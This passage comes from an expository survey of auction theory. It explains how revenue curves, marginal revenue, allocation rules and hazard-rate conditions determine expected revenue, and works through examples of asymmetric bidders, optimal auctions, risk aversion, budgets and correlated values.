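It is often easier to draw a revenue curve than to write down a distribution, and every non-negative concave function R on [0,1] is the revenue curve of some distribution. Given R, set v(q) = R(q)/q for q > 0. To be a demand curve, v must never rise with q. If 0 < a < b, concavity puts R(a) on or above the line from (0, R(0)) to (b, R(b)), and since R(0) ≥ 0, R(a) ≥ (a/b)·R(b). Dividing by a gives v(a) ≥ v(b). Drawing q uniformly from [0,1] and giving the bidder the value v(q) then produces a distribution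 with the revenue curve R. Feng and colleagues state the result in this form.

If the distribution has no density, however, formulas that average over quantiles can give the wrong answer. Ahunbay and Vetta (2021), in *Improved Two Sample Revenue Guarantees via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, illustrate this with a bidder whose value is always 1, so that R(q) = q. The seller does not know the distribution, sees two sample values from it, and posts whichever would have earned more on the samples. Both samples are 1, so the seller posts 1 and always earns 1. A calculation in quantiles gives 2/3 instead, because it assigns each sample its own quantile drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and treats the price as selling with only that probability.

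The number 2/3 is still meaningful as a limit. If values are instead uniform between 1 and 1 + ε, the seller posts the lower sample. A fresh draw exceeds that price with probability 2/3, so revenue approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks to 0. Ahunbay and Vetta prove more generally that every non-negative concave function R on [0,1] is the uniform limit of revenue curves of regular distributions that have densities. They join points on R with straight lines, on an ever finer grid, and add a small term, q(1 − q)/n, which spreads any point mass over a short range of values. For R(q) = q, this gives exactly the uniform distribution between 1 and 1 + 1/n.

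They conclude that, for the seller with two samples, the worst case over regular distributions equals the worst case over concave curves, even if it is reached only in the limit. This helps a computer search for the worst case, because concavity is a set of linear inequalities in the heights of the curve, whereas regularity written in terms of prices and probabilities gives polynomial inequalities of degree three.

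### The monotone-hazard-rate condition

Some results need more than concavity. The usual stronger condition concerns the hazard rate,

h(v) = f(v)/(1 − F(v)).

The term "hazard rate" comes from the study of how long devices last, where it is the rate at which surviving devices fail. For a seller, it is the rate at which bidders still willing to buy drop out as the price rises. A distribution has a monotone hazard rate if h never falls as v rises. Hartline lists the uniform, normal and exponential distributions as examples.

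Marginal revenue is v − 1/h(v), where h is the hazard rate. If h never falls, then 1/h never rises, so marginal revenue grows at least as fast as the value. Regularity requires only that marginal revenue never fall. *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (2025) expresses both conditions using a parameter α that Cole and Roughgarden introduced in 2014. A distribution is α-strongly regular if marginal revenue rises by at least α for each unit increase in value, so α = 0 is regularity and α = 1 is the monotone hazard rate condition.

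Marginal revenue is 2v − 1 for uniform values and v − 1 for exponential values. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate of 1, so it only just meets the monotone hazard rate condition. The equal-revenue distribution has a concave revenue curve but fails the condition because its hazard rate, h(v) = 1/v, decreases in v. The distribution F(v) = 1 − 1/v² for v ≥ 1 lies between the exponential and equal-revenue distributions. Its revenue curve is R(q) = √q and its marginal revenue is v/2, so it is α-strongly regular with α = 1/2.

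The stronger condition, that the hazard rate h never falls, keeps the revenue curve from peaking near q = 0. As the price rises from zero, the remaining bidders drop out at rate h, so the probability of a sale at price v is e^(−H(v)), where H(v) is the integral of h from 0 to v. Because h never falls, H(v) is at most v·h(v). At a monopoly price above the lowest value, marginal revenue is zero, so v·h(v) = 1 and H(v) is at most 1. The monopolist therefore sells with probability at least 1/e, about 37%. The exponential distribution attains this bound, so it cannot be raised.

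Hartline uses the same function to prove that the average value is at most e times the monopoly revenue when h never falls. In that case H is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at the monopoly price. Replacing H with that tangent can only raise the sale probabilities, and adding these up over all prices gives the bound. The ratio is e for exponential values, 2 for uniform values and infinite for equal-revenue values.

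For α strictly between 0 and 1, *Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014) gives the bound q* ≥ α^(1/(1−α)). The bound is 1/4 at α = 1/2, approaches 1/e as α approaches 1, and approaches 0 as α approaches 0. The limit of 0 is consistent with the triangular distributions, which are regular and whose revenue curves can peak at any quantile, however small.

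## Computing the expected revenue of any auction from the revenue curve

The revenue curve gives the expected revenue from one bidder who faces a posted price. It also gives the expected revenue of any auction, because the auction's rules affect a bidder's average payment only through the allocation rule y(q), the probability that the bidder wins with quantile q. Averaged over the bidder's own quantile, the expected payment is

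∫R′(q)·y(q) dq,

which will be called the slope formula. It also equals

R(1)·y(1) + ∫(−y′(q))·R(q) dq,

the height formula. Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and integration by parts turns one into the other when R(0) = 0. Both formulas assume that the weakest type, the bidder with quantile 1, gains nothing on average. The seller's expected revenue is the sum over the bidders.

A bidder's chance of winning, y, often drops suddenly at some quantile, where it has no derivative. A drop of size d at quantile a counts as a point weight and adds d·R(a) to the height formula. For a posted price of v(a), y drops from 1 to 0 at a, so the formula correctly gives an expected payment of R(a). Bergemann and colleagues avoid the derivative by integrating R against the changes in y, which covers both sudden drops and smooth declines.

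The term R(1)·y(1) is positive if the weakest type has a positive value and sometimes wins. If values are uniform between 20 and 30, a posted price of 20 always sells, so y never falls and the whole payment is R(1) = 20. Some papers, such as *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015), avoid this term by assuming R(1) = 0.

At the other end, the slope formula fails if R(0) is positive. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values drawn from the equal-revenue distribution. The revenue curve is flat, so the slope formula gives zero. The height formula correctly gives 1 per bidder. The auction's revenue is the lower of the two values, which exceeds p with probability 1/p² for p above 1 and so averages 2.

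### An auction as a lottery over posted prices

Hartline proves the height formula by replacing the auction with a random posted price. The price for one bidder is v(a), where a is a random quantile that is at most q with probability 1 − y(q), for every q. A bidder with quantile q buys when a is above q, which happens with probability y(q), the same as their chance of winning the auction.

By the payment formula, the chances of winning determine the expected payments, so the bidder also pays the same on average. The seller earns R(a) when the lottery draws a, and the density of a is −y′(a), which gives the integral in the height formula. If y(1) is positive, the seller posts the lowest price, v(1), with probability y(1) and earns R(1). If y(0) is below 1, the seller refuses to sell with probability 1 − y(0) and earns nothing.

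For example, suppose a bidder with a uniform value on [0,1] wins for certain in the top quarter of quantiles, wins half the time in the middle half, and never wins in the bottom quarter. Then y drops by 1/2 at q = 1/4 and again at q = 3/4, so the lottery posts a price of 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. Each price earns 3/16 in expectation, so the expected payment is 3/16. The payment formula gives the same result, since bidders in the top quarter pay 1/2 on average, bidders in the middle half pay 1/8, and (1/4)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/8) = 3/16.

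In a second-price auction, each bidder actually faces a random price, set by the highest rival value. Bidders in a first-price auction face no posted price, but on average they pay the same as if they did.

### The value of the sale minus the bidders' gains

Bulow and Roberts derive the slope formula differently. The seller's revenue is the item's total value to whoever receives it, minus what the bidders gain. For one bidder, the average value received is ∫v(q)·y(q) dq.

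To find the bidder's gain, recall that it rises with the value at a rate equal to the chance of winning. A bidder with quantile q therefore gains the integral of y(s)·(−v′(s)) over all the weaker quantiles s, from q to 1. To average this over q, count how often each s appears. It appears in the gain of every bidder stronger than s, and a bidder is stronger than s with probability s. The average gain is therefore ∫s·(−v′(s))·y(s) ds, and subtracting it from the average value leaves

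∫(v(q) + q·v′(q))·y(q) dq = ∫R′(q)·y(q) dq.

Summing over the bidders shows that the seller's expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of the winner, counting an unsold item as zero. In the running example without a reserve, the winner's value averages 2/3 and marginal revenue is 2v − 1, so expected revenue is 2(2/3) − 1 = 1/3. Finding the best auction therefore reduces to choosing who wins.

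The equality holds only on average over the bidder's own value. In the running example, a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.32 on average, but the marginal revenue times the chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. For a bidder with value 0.3, the payment is 0.045 and the product is −0.12. Averaged over all values, both come to 1/6.

If the weakest types gain something, the seller's expected revenue is lower than the winner's expected marginal revenue by the sum of their expected gains. In Bulow and Roberts's example, bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and bidder B's between 10 and 30. In an ascending auction with no minimum bid, B always wins and pays A's value, which averages 5. But B's marginal revenue, 2v − 30, averages 10. The difference of 5 is the gain of B's weakest type, who values the item at 10, always wins and pays 5 on average. A minimum bid of 10 removes this gain and raises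 revenue to 10.

Neither derivation uses concavity, so both formulas also hold for irregular distributions.

### Revenue from two alike bidders

In a second-price auction with two alike bidders and no reserve, y(q) = 1 − q, so −y′(q) = 1 and y(1) = 0. Each bidder's expected payment is simply the area under the revenue curve, and the seller's revenue is

2∫R(q) dq.

*Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* (2020) credits this formula to Dhangwatnotai and colleagues. The formula expresses revenue as an area, so it gives lower bounds on the auction's revenue when the curve is concave. For two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1], the expected revenue is 2∫q(1 − q) dq = 1/3, the average of the lower value.

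For two bidders with independent exponential values of mean 1, the expected revenue of a second-price auction without a reserve is 2∫₀¹(−q ln q) dq = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. A direct calculation gives the same result. The revenue is the lower of the two values, and both values exceed p with probability e^(−2p), so the lower value is exponential with mean 1/2.

The formula also holds when the value distribution has point masses, provided the bidder with the lower randomised quantile wins a tie. For example, if two bidders can each buy the item in a shop for 1/2, the area under the revenue curve is 1/16 + 1/12 = 7/48. Expected revenue is then 7/24 ≈ 0.29, about 0.04 less than without the shop.

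Now add a reserve of 1/2 to the running example. The chance of winning is 1 − q up to q = 1/2, where it drops from 1/2 to zero. Each bidder's expected payment has two parts, one from the smooth decline and one from the drop:

∫R(q) dq from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/12, plus (1/2)·R(1/2) = 1/8.

Doubling gives 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Both values exceed the reserve a quarter of the time, and the average price is then 2/3, which contributes the 1/6. Exactly one value exceeds it half the time, and the price is then 1/2, which contributes the 1/4. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) splits revenue the same way for any number of bidders.

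On the graph, the reserve replaces the falling right half of the revenue curve with a flat line at the height of the peak. The area under the right half rises by 1/24, from 1/12 to 1/8, and revenue rises by twice that, or 1/12. For two exponential bidders, a reserve of 1 flattens the curve from q = 1/e onwards and raises revenue from 0.5 to about 0.668. This is a gain of about a third, compared with a quarter for uniform values.

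The formula also applies when the seller posts a single price to both bidders. At the best price of about 0.577, a bidder with a uniformly distributed value accepts with probability 0.423. If both accept, the seller picks one at random, so a willing bidder gets the item with probability 1 − 0.423/2 ≈ 0.789. So y drops once, from 0.789 to 0 at q = 0.423, and revenue is 2 × 0.789 × R(0.423) ≈ 0.385, as before.

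### The weight with more bidders

With n alike bidders and no reserve, y(q) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Differentiating and adding up over the bidders gives

revenue = ∫n(n − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²·R(q) dq.

The total weight on R(q) is n, because each bidder's chance of winning falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 1. As n grows, the weight moves towards strong types, whose q is near 0.

| Bidders | Weight on R(q) | Average quantile under the weight | Share of weight on the top tenth | Revenue, uniform on [0,1] | Revenue, exponential with mean 1 |
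|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6(1 − q) | 1/3 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 20(1 − q)³ | 1/5 | 34% | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 90(1 − q)⁸ | 1/10 | 61% | 0.82 | 1.93 |

The price a bidder faces is the highest of n − 1 rival values. With many rivals, that value is probably near the top of the distribution, so revenue depends mostly on the left end of the curve. With ten bidders, only 0.2% of the weight lies beyond q = 1/2, so a reserve that changes the curve there adds very little revenue.

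The formula also gives the average second-highest value. Since R(q) = q·v(q), the integrand is v(q) times n(n − 1)q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻², the density of the second-lowest of n uniform quantiles. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) uses the same density, counting quantiles from the bottom.

Selling more units moves the weight toward higher quantiles. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) uses the revenue curve to study sales of several identical units. Suppose three bidders compete for two units and both winners pay the lowest of the three values. A bidder loses only if both rivals are stronger, so y(q) = 1 − q² and the weight is 6q, compared with 6(1 − q) for one unit. With uniform values, revenue is 1/2 whether one or two units are sold. With exponential values, the second unit lowers revenue from 0.83 to 0.67, because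 the curve peaks left of the middle.

### Revenue equivalence

The formulas contain the revenue curve and the allocation rule but no bids or payment rules. Two auctions therefore have the same expected revenue if each bidder's chance of winning at each quantile is the same in both, and the weakest types gain nothing in either. This is the general form of revenue equivalence. The first condition holds whenever the same bidder always wins in both auctions.

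When bidders are alike, the highest value wins in the usual equilibria of the first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, so all three have the same expected revenue. A bidder with a given value also pays the same on average in each. The bidder with value 0.8 in the running example, whose expected payment is 0.32, bids 0.32 in the all-pay auction and pays it whether they win or lose.

Hartline uses this to find equilibrium bids, starting from the guess that the highest value wins, which fixes the expected payment at v²/2. In a first-price auction the expected payment is the bid times the probability of winning, v, so the bid must be v/2. In an all-pay auction the expected payment is the bid itself, so the bid must be v²/2. Both bids increase with the value, which confirms the guess. It remains to check that no bidder gains by bidding outside the range of these formulas.

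The equivalence still holds with a reserve if the same types take part. With a reserve of 1/2, a bidder with value 0.8 has an expected payment of 0.445, so the bidder bids about 0.556 in the first-price auction. To exclude the same bidders from an all-pay auction, the seller must set the minimum bid at 1/4, because a bidder with value 1/2 wins only half the time and so would pay at most 1/4 to take part.

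Revenue equivalence applies to particular equilibria of an auction. For example, a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1] has an equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The first bidder wins at every quantile, so expected revenue is R(1) = 0, compared with 1/3 when both bidders bid their values.

### When the bidders differ

With unlike bidders the first-price and second-price auctions usually have different winners. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, present an example from Vickrey in which one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,2]. In the first-price equilibrium, the weaker bidder bids

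4(1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))/(3v),

and the stronger bidder bids

4(√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)/(3v).

Both bidders bid between 0 and 2/3. The weaker bidder faces tougher competition, so it bids more than the stronger bidder would at the same value. The weaker bidder bids 0.55 with a value of 0.9, while the stronger bidder bids only 0.43 with a value of 1. The weaker bidder therefore wins, though it would lose a second-price auction.

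Selling to the weaker bidder is good for the seller here, because at these values the weaker bidder's marginal revenue, 2v − 1, is 0.8, and the stronger bidder's, 2v − 2, is zero. Overall, the weaker bidder wins a third of first-price auctions but only a quarter of second-price auctions, so in one auction in twelve the first-price format sells to the bidder with the lower value. In those cases the winner's marginal revenue averages about 0.51 more than the loser's. The first-price auction therefore earns about 0.459, compared with 5/12 ≈ 0.417 for the second-price auction.

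The first-price auction can also earn less than the second-price auction. Suppose that one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is zero half the time and otherwise uniform on [0,1]. At any positive value both have the same marginal revenue, 2v − 1. The second bidder is weaker and again bids more aggressively, so it sometimes wins with a lower positive value than the first bidder's, and its marginal revenue is then lower too. Provided that the first bidder always beats a rival with value zero, the first-price auction must earn less than the second-price auction, whose expected revenue is 1/6.

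Research on this comparison fits both examples. Kirkegaard (2012), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Ranking Asymmetric Auctions*, found that the first-price auction earns more, roughly, if the stronger bidder's distribution is flatter and more spread out than the weaker one's. A flatter distribution has a lower density, which lowers marginal revenue at a given value. Gavious and Minchuk (2014), in *Ranking asymmetric auctions*, studied nearly uniform distributions over the same range of values. They found that differences between the bidders at low values reduce revenue more in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction, while differences at high values always raise first-price revenue.

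### Finding the allocation rule

To compute revenue with these formulas, one must already know the auction's allocation rule. In a second-price auction, the rule follows directly from truthful bidding. In other formats, one must first solve for the equilibrium, which can be hard when bidders' values come from different distributions. Hartline's shortcut does not help in that case because there is no obvious guess about who wins.

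Ding's solution of the two-bidder all-pay auction shows how the two steps fit together. At a bid of b, let q₁ and q₂ be the quantiles at which the bidders make that bid. Raising the bid slightly costs db for certain, and in equilibrium this must equal the bidder's value times the added chance of winning. For bidder 1 the added chance is the fall in q₂, and for bidder 2 it is the fall in q₁, so

v₁(q₁)·(−dq₂) = db and v₂(q₂)·(−dq₁) = db.

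Dividing one condition by the other gives dq₁/v₁(q₁) = dq₂/v₂(q₂). Both bidders make their highest bid at quantile zero, so q₁ and q₂ lead to the same bid when the integral of 1/v₁ from 0 to q₁ equals the integral of 1/v₂ from 0 to q₂.

For the uniform bidders on [0,1] and [0,2], the condition becomes 1 − q₂ = (1 − q₁)², so at quantile q the weaker bidder wins with probability (1 − q)² and the stronger with probability √(1 − q). Putting these probabilities into the height formula gives an expected payment of 1/6 for the weaker bidder and 4/15 for the stronger. The total is 13/30 ≈ 0.433, which lies between the revenues of the second-price and first-price auctions. Ding also proves that when two bidders have different value distributions, the all-pay auction sometimes sells to the one with the lower value.

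Roughgarden and colleagues point out that most first-price auctions have no closed-form equilibrium when bidders' values have different distributions, so the allocation rule has to be computed numerically. Without solving for the equilibrium, they use the fact that no bidder can gain by changing their bid to show that the winner's expected value for the item is always at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the highest possible. This result doesn't give a figure for the seller's revenue.

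## The revenue-maximising auction and the assumptions behind it

The seller's expected revenue equals the winner's expected marginal revenue minus the gains of the weakest types. The seller can therefore choose the best outcome separately for each possible set of values. The best choice is to sell to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue if it is positive, and otherwise to keep the item. No other rule does better at any set of values, so none does better on average.

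For honest bidding to be an equilibrium, a bidder's chance of winning must also never fall as their value rises. Concave revenue curves guarantee this, because raising a bidder's value then never lowers their marginal revenue, and the rivals' marginal revenues do not change. So a bidder who wins with a value of 8 also wins with a value of 9. If R is not concave, the rule might sell to the bidder at 8 but not at 9, so the seller must iron the curve first, which sometimes requires a lottery.

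The winner pays the lowest value with which they would still have won, and losers pay nothing. As in a second-price auction, a bidder's report affects whether they buy but not the price, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. A bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing, because marginal revenue is minus infinity below that value and so the price never falls below it. The seller's expected revenue therefore equals the winner's expected marginal revenue. Bulow and Roberts call this procedure the second marginal revenue auction.

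### Two unlike bidders

In Bulow and Roberts's example, where A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's between 10 and 30, the marginal revenues are

2v − 10 for A, and 2v − 30 for B.

These are zero at 5 and 15, which become the reserve prices for A and B respectively. If both values are above their reserves, A wins when A's value exceeds B's value minus 10. Suppose A reports 8 and B reports 17. Their marginal revenues are 6 and 4, so A wins. A pays 7, the value at which A's marginal revenue would equal B's.

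B's value is never below A's, so whenever A wins, the item goes to the bidder who values it less. This happens in three auctions out of sixteen, and the seller keeps the item in another two.

Expected revenue is the average of the highest positive marginal revenue, counting an unsold item as zero. A's marginal revenue is uniform between −10 and 10 and B's is uniform between −10 and 30. For t between 0 and 10, both are below t with probability

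(t + 10)/20 × (t + 10)/40 = (t + 10)²/800.

For t between 10 and 30, A's is certainly below t, so the probability is (t + 10)/40. The average of a quantity that is never negative is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, so revenue is

∫₀¹⁰ (1 − (t + 10)²/800) dt + ∫₁₀³⁰ (1 − (t + 10)/40) dt = 85/12 + 5 ≈ 12.08.

| Way of selling | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Ascending auction, no minimum bid | 5 |
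| Minimum bid of 10 | 10 |
| Minimum bid of 15 | 11.25 |
| Second-price auction with separate reserves of 5 for A and 15 for B | 11.88 |
| Marginal-revenue auction | 12.08 |
| Charging the higher value, if the seller knew it | 20 |

With a minimum bid of 15, B buys three quarters of the time and A never does. Separate reserves add 0.63 to average revenue, because the seller can sell to A when B's value is below 15. The marginal-revenue auction sometimes sells to A even when B would pay 15. This makes B's price the larger of 15 and A's value plus 10, which lowers B's average payment from 11.25 to 11.04. A's average payment is 1.04, so average revenue is 12.08, compared with 11.88 under separate reserves.

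Under the same rule, if the seller values the item at 4, each bidder's reserve rises to the value at which their marginal revenue is 4, which is 7 for A and 17 for B. The item sells less often, but when it sells, the same bidder wins as before. The price changes only if the runner-up's marginal revenue is below 4.

A bidder can be worse off for being willing to pay more. Suppose a lone bidder's value is uniform between 20 and 30. The seller maximises revenue by charging 20, so the bidder always buys and gains 5 on average. If the top four fifths of those values rise to 30, the revenue-maximising price becomes 30, and the bidder buys only 80% of the time and gains nothing. Bulow and Roberts compare this to a monopolist who responds to higher demand by selling less.

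With k identical items and bidders who each want one, the seller serves the k bidders with the highest positive marginal revenues. Each winner pays the lowest value that would still have won an item. With two items, A and B do not compete, so the seller posts prices of 5 and 15 and earns 2.5 + 11.25 = 13.75.

### Alike bidders

When bidders' values come from the same distribution and its revenue curve is concave, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest marginal revenue. The winner's value must exceed both the second-highest value and the monopoly price. The marginal-revenue auction is therefore a second-price auction with the monopoly price as its reserve, for any number of bidders.

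In the running example, marginal revenue is uniform between −1 and 1, and the same integral gives

∫₀¹ (1 − ((1 + t)/2)²) dt = 5/12.

This equals the revenue calculated earlier for the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and no procedure earns more from these two bidders.

*Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) studies a seller who receives a separate prediction of each bidder's value, for example from a machine-learning model. Even if all the values come from one distribution, the predictions lead the seller to hold different beliefs about the bidders, so a second-price auction with one reserve is no longer optimal. The paper proposes second-price auctions with a personal reserve for each bidder and finds that they come close to the optimum. In the table above, separate reserves likewise earn 98% of the maximum revenue.

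### The monopolist with several markets

Bulow and Roberts compare the seller to a monopolist with limited capacity who charges a different price in each of several markets. The monopolist serves customers in descending order of marginal revenue until capacity runs out or marginal revenue reaches zero.

They let the monopolist's capacity vary at random, which has the same role as the random rival in the auction. In a single market with demand p = 100 − q and capacity uniform between 0 and 100, the monopolist sells 50 units at a price of 50 when capacity is above 50, and otherwise sells its full capacity at the market-clearing price. A customer who values the good at 80 gets a unit whenever capacity is at least 20, which has probability 0.8, and a customer who values it at 40 never does. These are the winning probabilities in the running example with a reserve of 1/2, with values multiplied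 by 100.

The two problems differ in how the capacity limit works. Suppose A and B are markets of size 1 and the monopolist has one unit of capacity in total. Marginal revenue is equal in both markets when the monopolist sells 1/3 in A at a price of 6.67 and 2/3 in B at a price of 16.67, for a revenue of 13.33. The auction earns only 12.08. At those two prices, a bidder A with value 8 and a bidder B with value 17 would both want the item, but the seller has only one. The monopolist can serve everyone who wants to buy because enough other customers decline. Still, 13.33 is an upper limit on the auction's revenue, because any auction sells to A and B with probabilities that add up to at most 1 and cannot earn more from either bidder than that bidder's revenue curve allows. Bulow and Roberts show that the solution has the same form in both problems despite this difference.

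The two theories also make matching assumptions. Both rule out risk aversion or something equivalent and require a seller who can credibly refuse to sell.

Both also rule out resale, but the analogy fails once resale is allowed. If customers in a low-price market can resell to customers in a high-price one, economists usually assume that the resale market is competitive. The monopolist can then do no better than charge one price everywhere, which corresponds to a second-price auction. After an auction, however, resale is a negotiation between two people. When A wins at 7 with a value of 8, B would pay up to 17 for the item, and theory does not determine what price between 8 and 17 they will agree on, or whether they will reach a deal.

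The prospect of resale also changes the bidding, because A would bid for what B might later pay, and B might prefer to lose and buy from A. A's value then depends on B's, so 2v − 10 is no longer A's marginal revenue. The problem is severe in this example because B values the item more whenever A wins. It mostly disappears when the bidders are alike, because the bidder with the highest value wins and nobody has a reason to trade afterwards.

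### Risk-averse bidders and budgets

Suppose the two bidders in the running example are risk-averse, and a gain of g is worth √g to them. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy, so a reserve of 1/2 still earns 5/12 ≈ 0.417. In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder shades their bid less, because a slightly higher bid lowers the risk of losing. If the rival bids two thirds of their value, a bid of b wins with probability 3b/2. The bidder maximises b√(v − b), which gives b = 2v/3, so this is an equilibrium. The seller earns 2/3 of the average higher value, or 4/9 ≈ 0.444, without a reserve. The second-price auction with the monopoly reserve is no longer optimal, and revenue equivalence fails.

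Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions*, identified the property the original argument relies on and called it revenue linearity. They first redefined R(q) as the most the seller can earn from one bidder while selling with probability q, using any menu of winning chances and payments. For a risk-neutral bidder with a single private value and a concave curve, the best menu is a posted price, so R(q) = qv(q) as before.

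Under the allocation rule y from the earlier example, a bidder wins for certain in the top quarter of quantiles, half the time in the middle half and never in the bottom quarter. A coin toss between the best offers that sell with probability 1/4 and 3/4 implements y and earns the average of R(1/4) and R(3/4). Revenue linearity means that no other offer consistent with y earns more, and that the corresponding mixture of offers is also best for every other allocation rule. Formally, the best revenue under the sum of two rules is the sum of the best revenues under each. The best revenue under y is then ∫R′(q)y(q) dq, and it is optimal to sell to the bidder with the highest positive marginal revenue. Revenue linearity holds for risk-neutral bidders with one private value because the payment formula fixes their expected payments once y is given.

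Some bidders with more complicated preferences satisfy it too. The paper's example is a car that the seller can paint red or blue, where each bidder's values for the two colours are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The best price for a single bidder is √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 for either colour. With several bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with that reserve in which the winner picks the colour. This no longer holds if the values are uniform on [5,6], where even with one bidder the seller earns more from a menu that includes lotteries.

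Without revenue linearity, the marginal-revenue mechanism still earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible revenue from a single item, as long as bidders maximise expected utility and their types are independent. This guarantee holds even for bidders who are risk-averse or have budgets, and it improves with the number of items, to about 91% for twenty. The mechanism can be hard to run because it needs the best one-bidder menu for every sale probability. A bidder's quantile may also depend on the rivals, because there is no single ranking of, say, a bidder with a high value and a low budget against one with a lower value and more cash.

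Feng, Hartline and Li avoid these menus in *Simple Mechanisms for Agents with Non-linear Utilities* by using only prices per unit of winning probability. At a per-unit price p, a bidder can buy any chance z of winning and pays zp whether or not they win. A bidder with a budget of 0.5 and a value of 0.9 who faces a price of 0.8 buys a chance of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. A risk-averse bidder never buys a partial chance, because the average gain z(v − p) is largest at z = 0 or z = 1, where the outcome is also certain. Risk-averse bidders therefore have the same posted-price revenue curve qv(q) as risk-neutral ones.

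The paper then bounds the loss from using per-unit prices. For one bidder and any sale probability, the best menu can earn at most

- e times as much as per-unit prices if the bidder is risk-averse and the value distribution has a monotone hazard rate,
- no more than per-unit prices if the seller knows the bidder's budget and the distribution is regular,
- 3 times as much if the budget is private, but independent of a value with a regular distribution.

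If budgets and values are correlated, the factor has no upper bound. Suppose bidders with higher values have smaller budgets. The seller can charge low-value bidders a very large payment with small probability, and high-value bidders cannot pose as low-value bidders because they could not afford that payment. This removes most of the bidders' gains.

These are worst cases, and the losses in ordinary examples are much smaller. In the paper's example of 200 bidders with uniform values and 20 items, offering per-unit prices to one bidder after another came within a factor of 1.153 of an upper bound on revenue for risk-averse bidders, and within 1.095 for bidders with private budgets.

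Feng and colleagues also give an argument for ignoring these complications. Suppose the seller knows how much each bidder would buy on average at every per-unit price, but not the bidders' attitudes to risk or their budgets. Maximising marginal revenue then has the highest worst-case revenue of any mechanism. Its revenue depends only on the demand curves, so it earns the same whatever risk attitudes and budgets produce them, and no mechanism earns more if the bidders are ordinary risk-neutral ones. A seller who is confident that the bidders are risk-averse has less reason to judge mechanisms by their worst case, as the first-price auction above shows.

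### When marginal revenue depends on the chance of winning

In the standard model, selling to a bidder with probability 1/2 brings in half as much as a certain sale. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, study auctions in which this proportionality fails. One application is a form of risk aversion in which a bidder values a chance x of winning a dollar at less than x dollars.

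Suppose a single bidder has a value v uniform on [0,1] and thinks a chance x of a dollar is worth only x² dollars. If the seller gives the item away half the time, revenue is zero. Now suppose the seller asks the bidder to report v, tosses a coin, and charges 3v/4 if the bidder wins but pays the bidder v/4 if the bidder loses. A truthful bidder ends up with v/4 either way and has no reason to lie. The bidder still wins half the time, but the seller now earns v/4 on average, or 1/8 over all values, by insuring the bidder against the coin toss.

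The revenue from giving this bidder a chance x of winning is vx − (1 − v)x², so marginal revenue, v − 2(1 − v)x, falls as x rises. At v = 0.3, marginal revenue is negative for a certain sale but positive for a small chance. The seller should therefore sell this bidder a chance of about 21%, where marginal revenue is zero, whereas the standard rule would turn the bidder away. The best set of offers earns about 0.275, compared with 0.25 from the best posted price.

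The opposite case arises when bidders can invest before the auction to make the item more valuable to them. A bidder who is more likely to win invests more, so revenue rises more than proportionally with the chance of winning. The paper's example has one strong bidder and two weak ones, and revenue is the standard marginal revenue times x². Myerson's auction earns 0.461, less than the 0.467 from selling to the strong bidder every time. Myerson's auction gives all three bidders a reasonable chance of winning, so all three invest, although only the winner can use the investment.

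The optimum earns 0.474 and favours the strong bidder. When that bidder's value is at the median of its distribution, a weak bidder needs a value in the top 9% of its own distribution to win, compared with the top 33% in Myerson's auction. The item still goes to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, but a bidder's marginal revenue now depends on its chance of winning. That chance depends on everyone's marginal revenue, so the seller has to solve for both together.

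### Correlated values

If bidders' values are correlated, each bidder's value gives information about the others'. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller can sometimes use this information to earn as much as if the seller knew every bidder's value.

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the values coincide with probability 3/4. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 1 gains nothing, and a bidder with value 2 gains 1 when the rival's value is 1, or 1/4 on average. Now add a side payment that depends only on the rival's report. Each bidder receives 1/8 if the rival reports 1 and pays 3/8 if the rival reports 2. For a bidder with value 1 this averages

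(3/4)(−1/8) + (1/4)(3/8) = 0,

and for a bidder with value 2 it averages

(1/4)(−1/8) + (3/4)(3/8) = 1/4.

This equals the gain of each type, so each bidder is just willing to take part. A bidder's own report does not affect their side payment, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. The second-price auction earns 1.375 and the side payments add 0.25, for a total of 1.625. This is the average of the higher value, so the bidders keep nothing on average.

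The method works for any correlation, however weak, but the payments grow as the correlation shrinks. If the values coincide with probability 0.51, each bidder must receive about 12 or pay about 12.5, for an item worth at most 2. The seller then earns 1.745. At exactly 0.5 the values are independent and no such payments exist, so the seller can earn at most 1.5, by charging 2. Such a jump is a reason to doubt the result as a guide to practice, and the literature has found several conditions on which it depends:

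- **Losses.** A bidder must accept a deal that is fair on average but can leave them out of pocket. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder may end up worse off after the auction.
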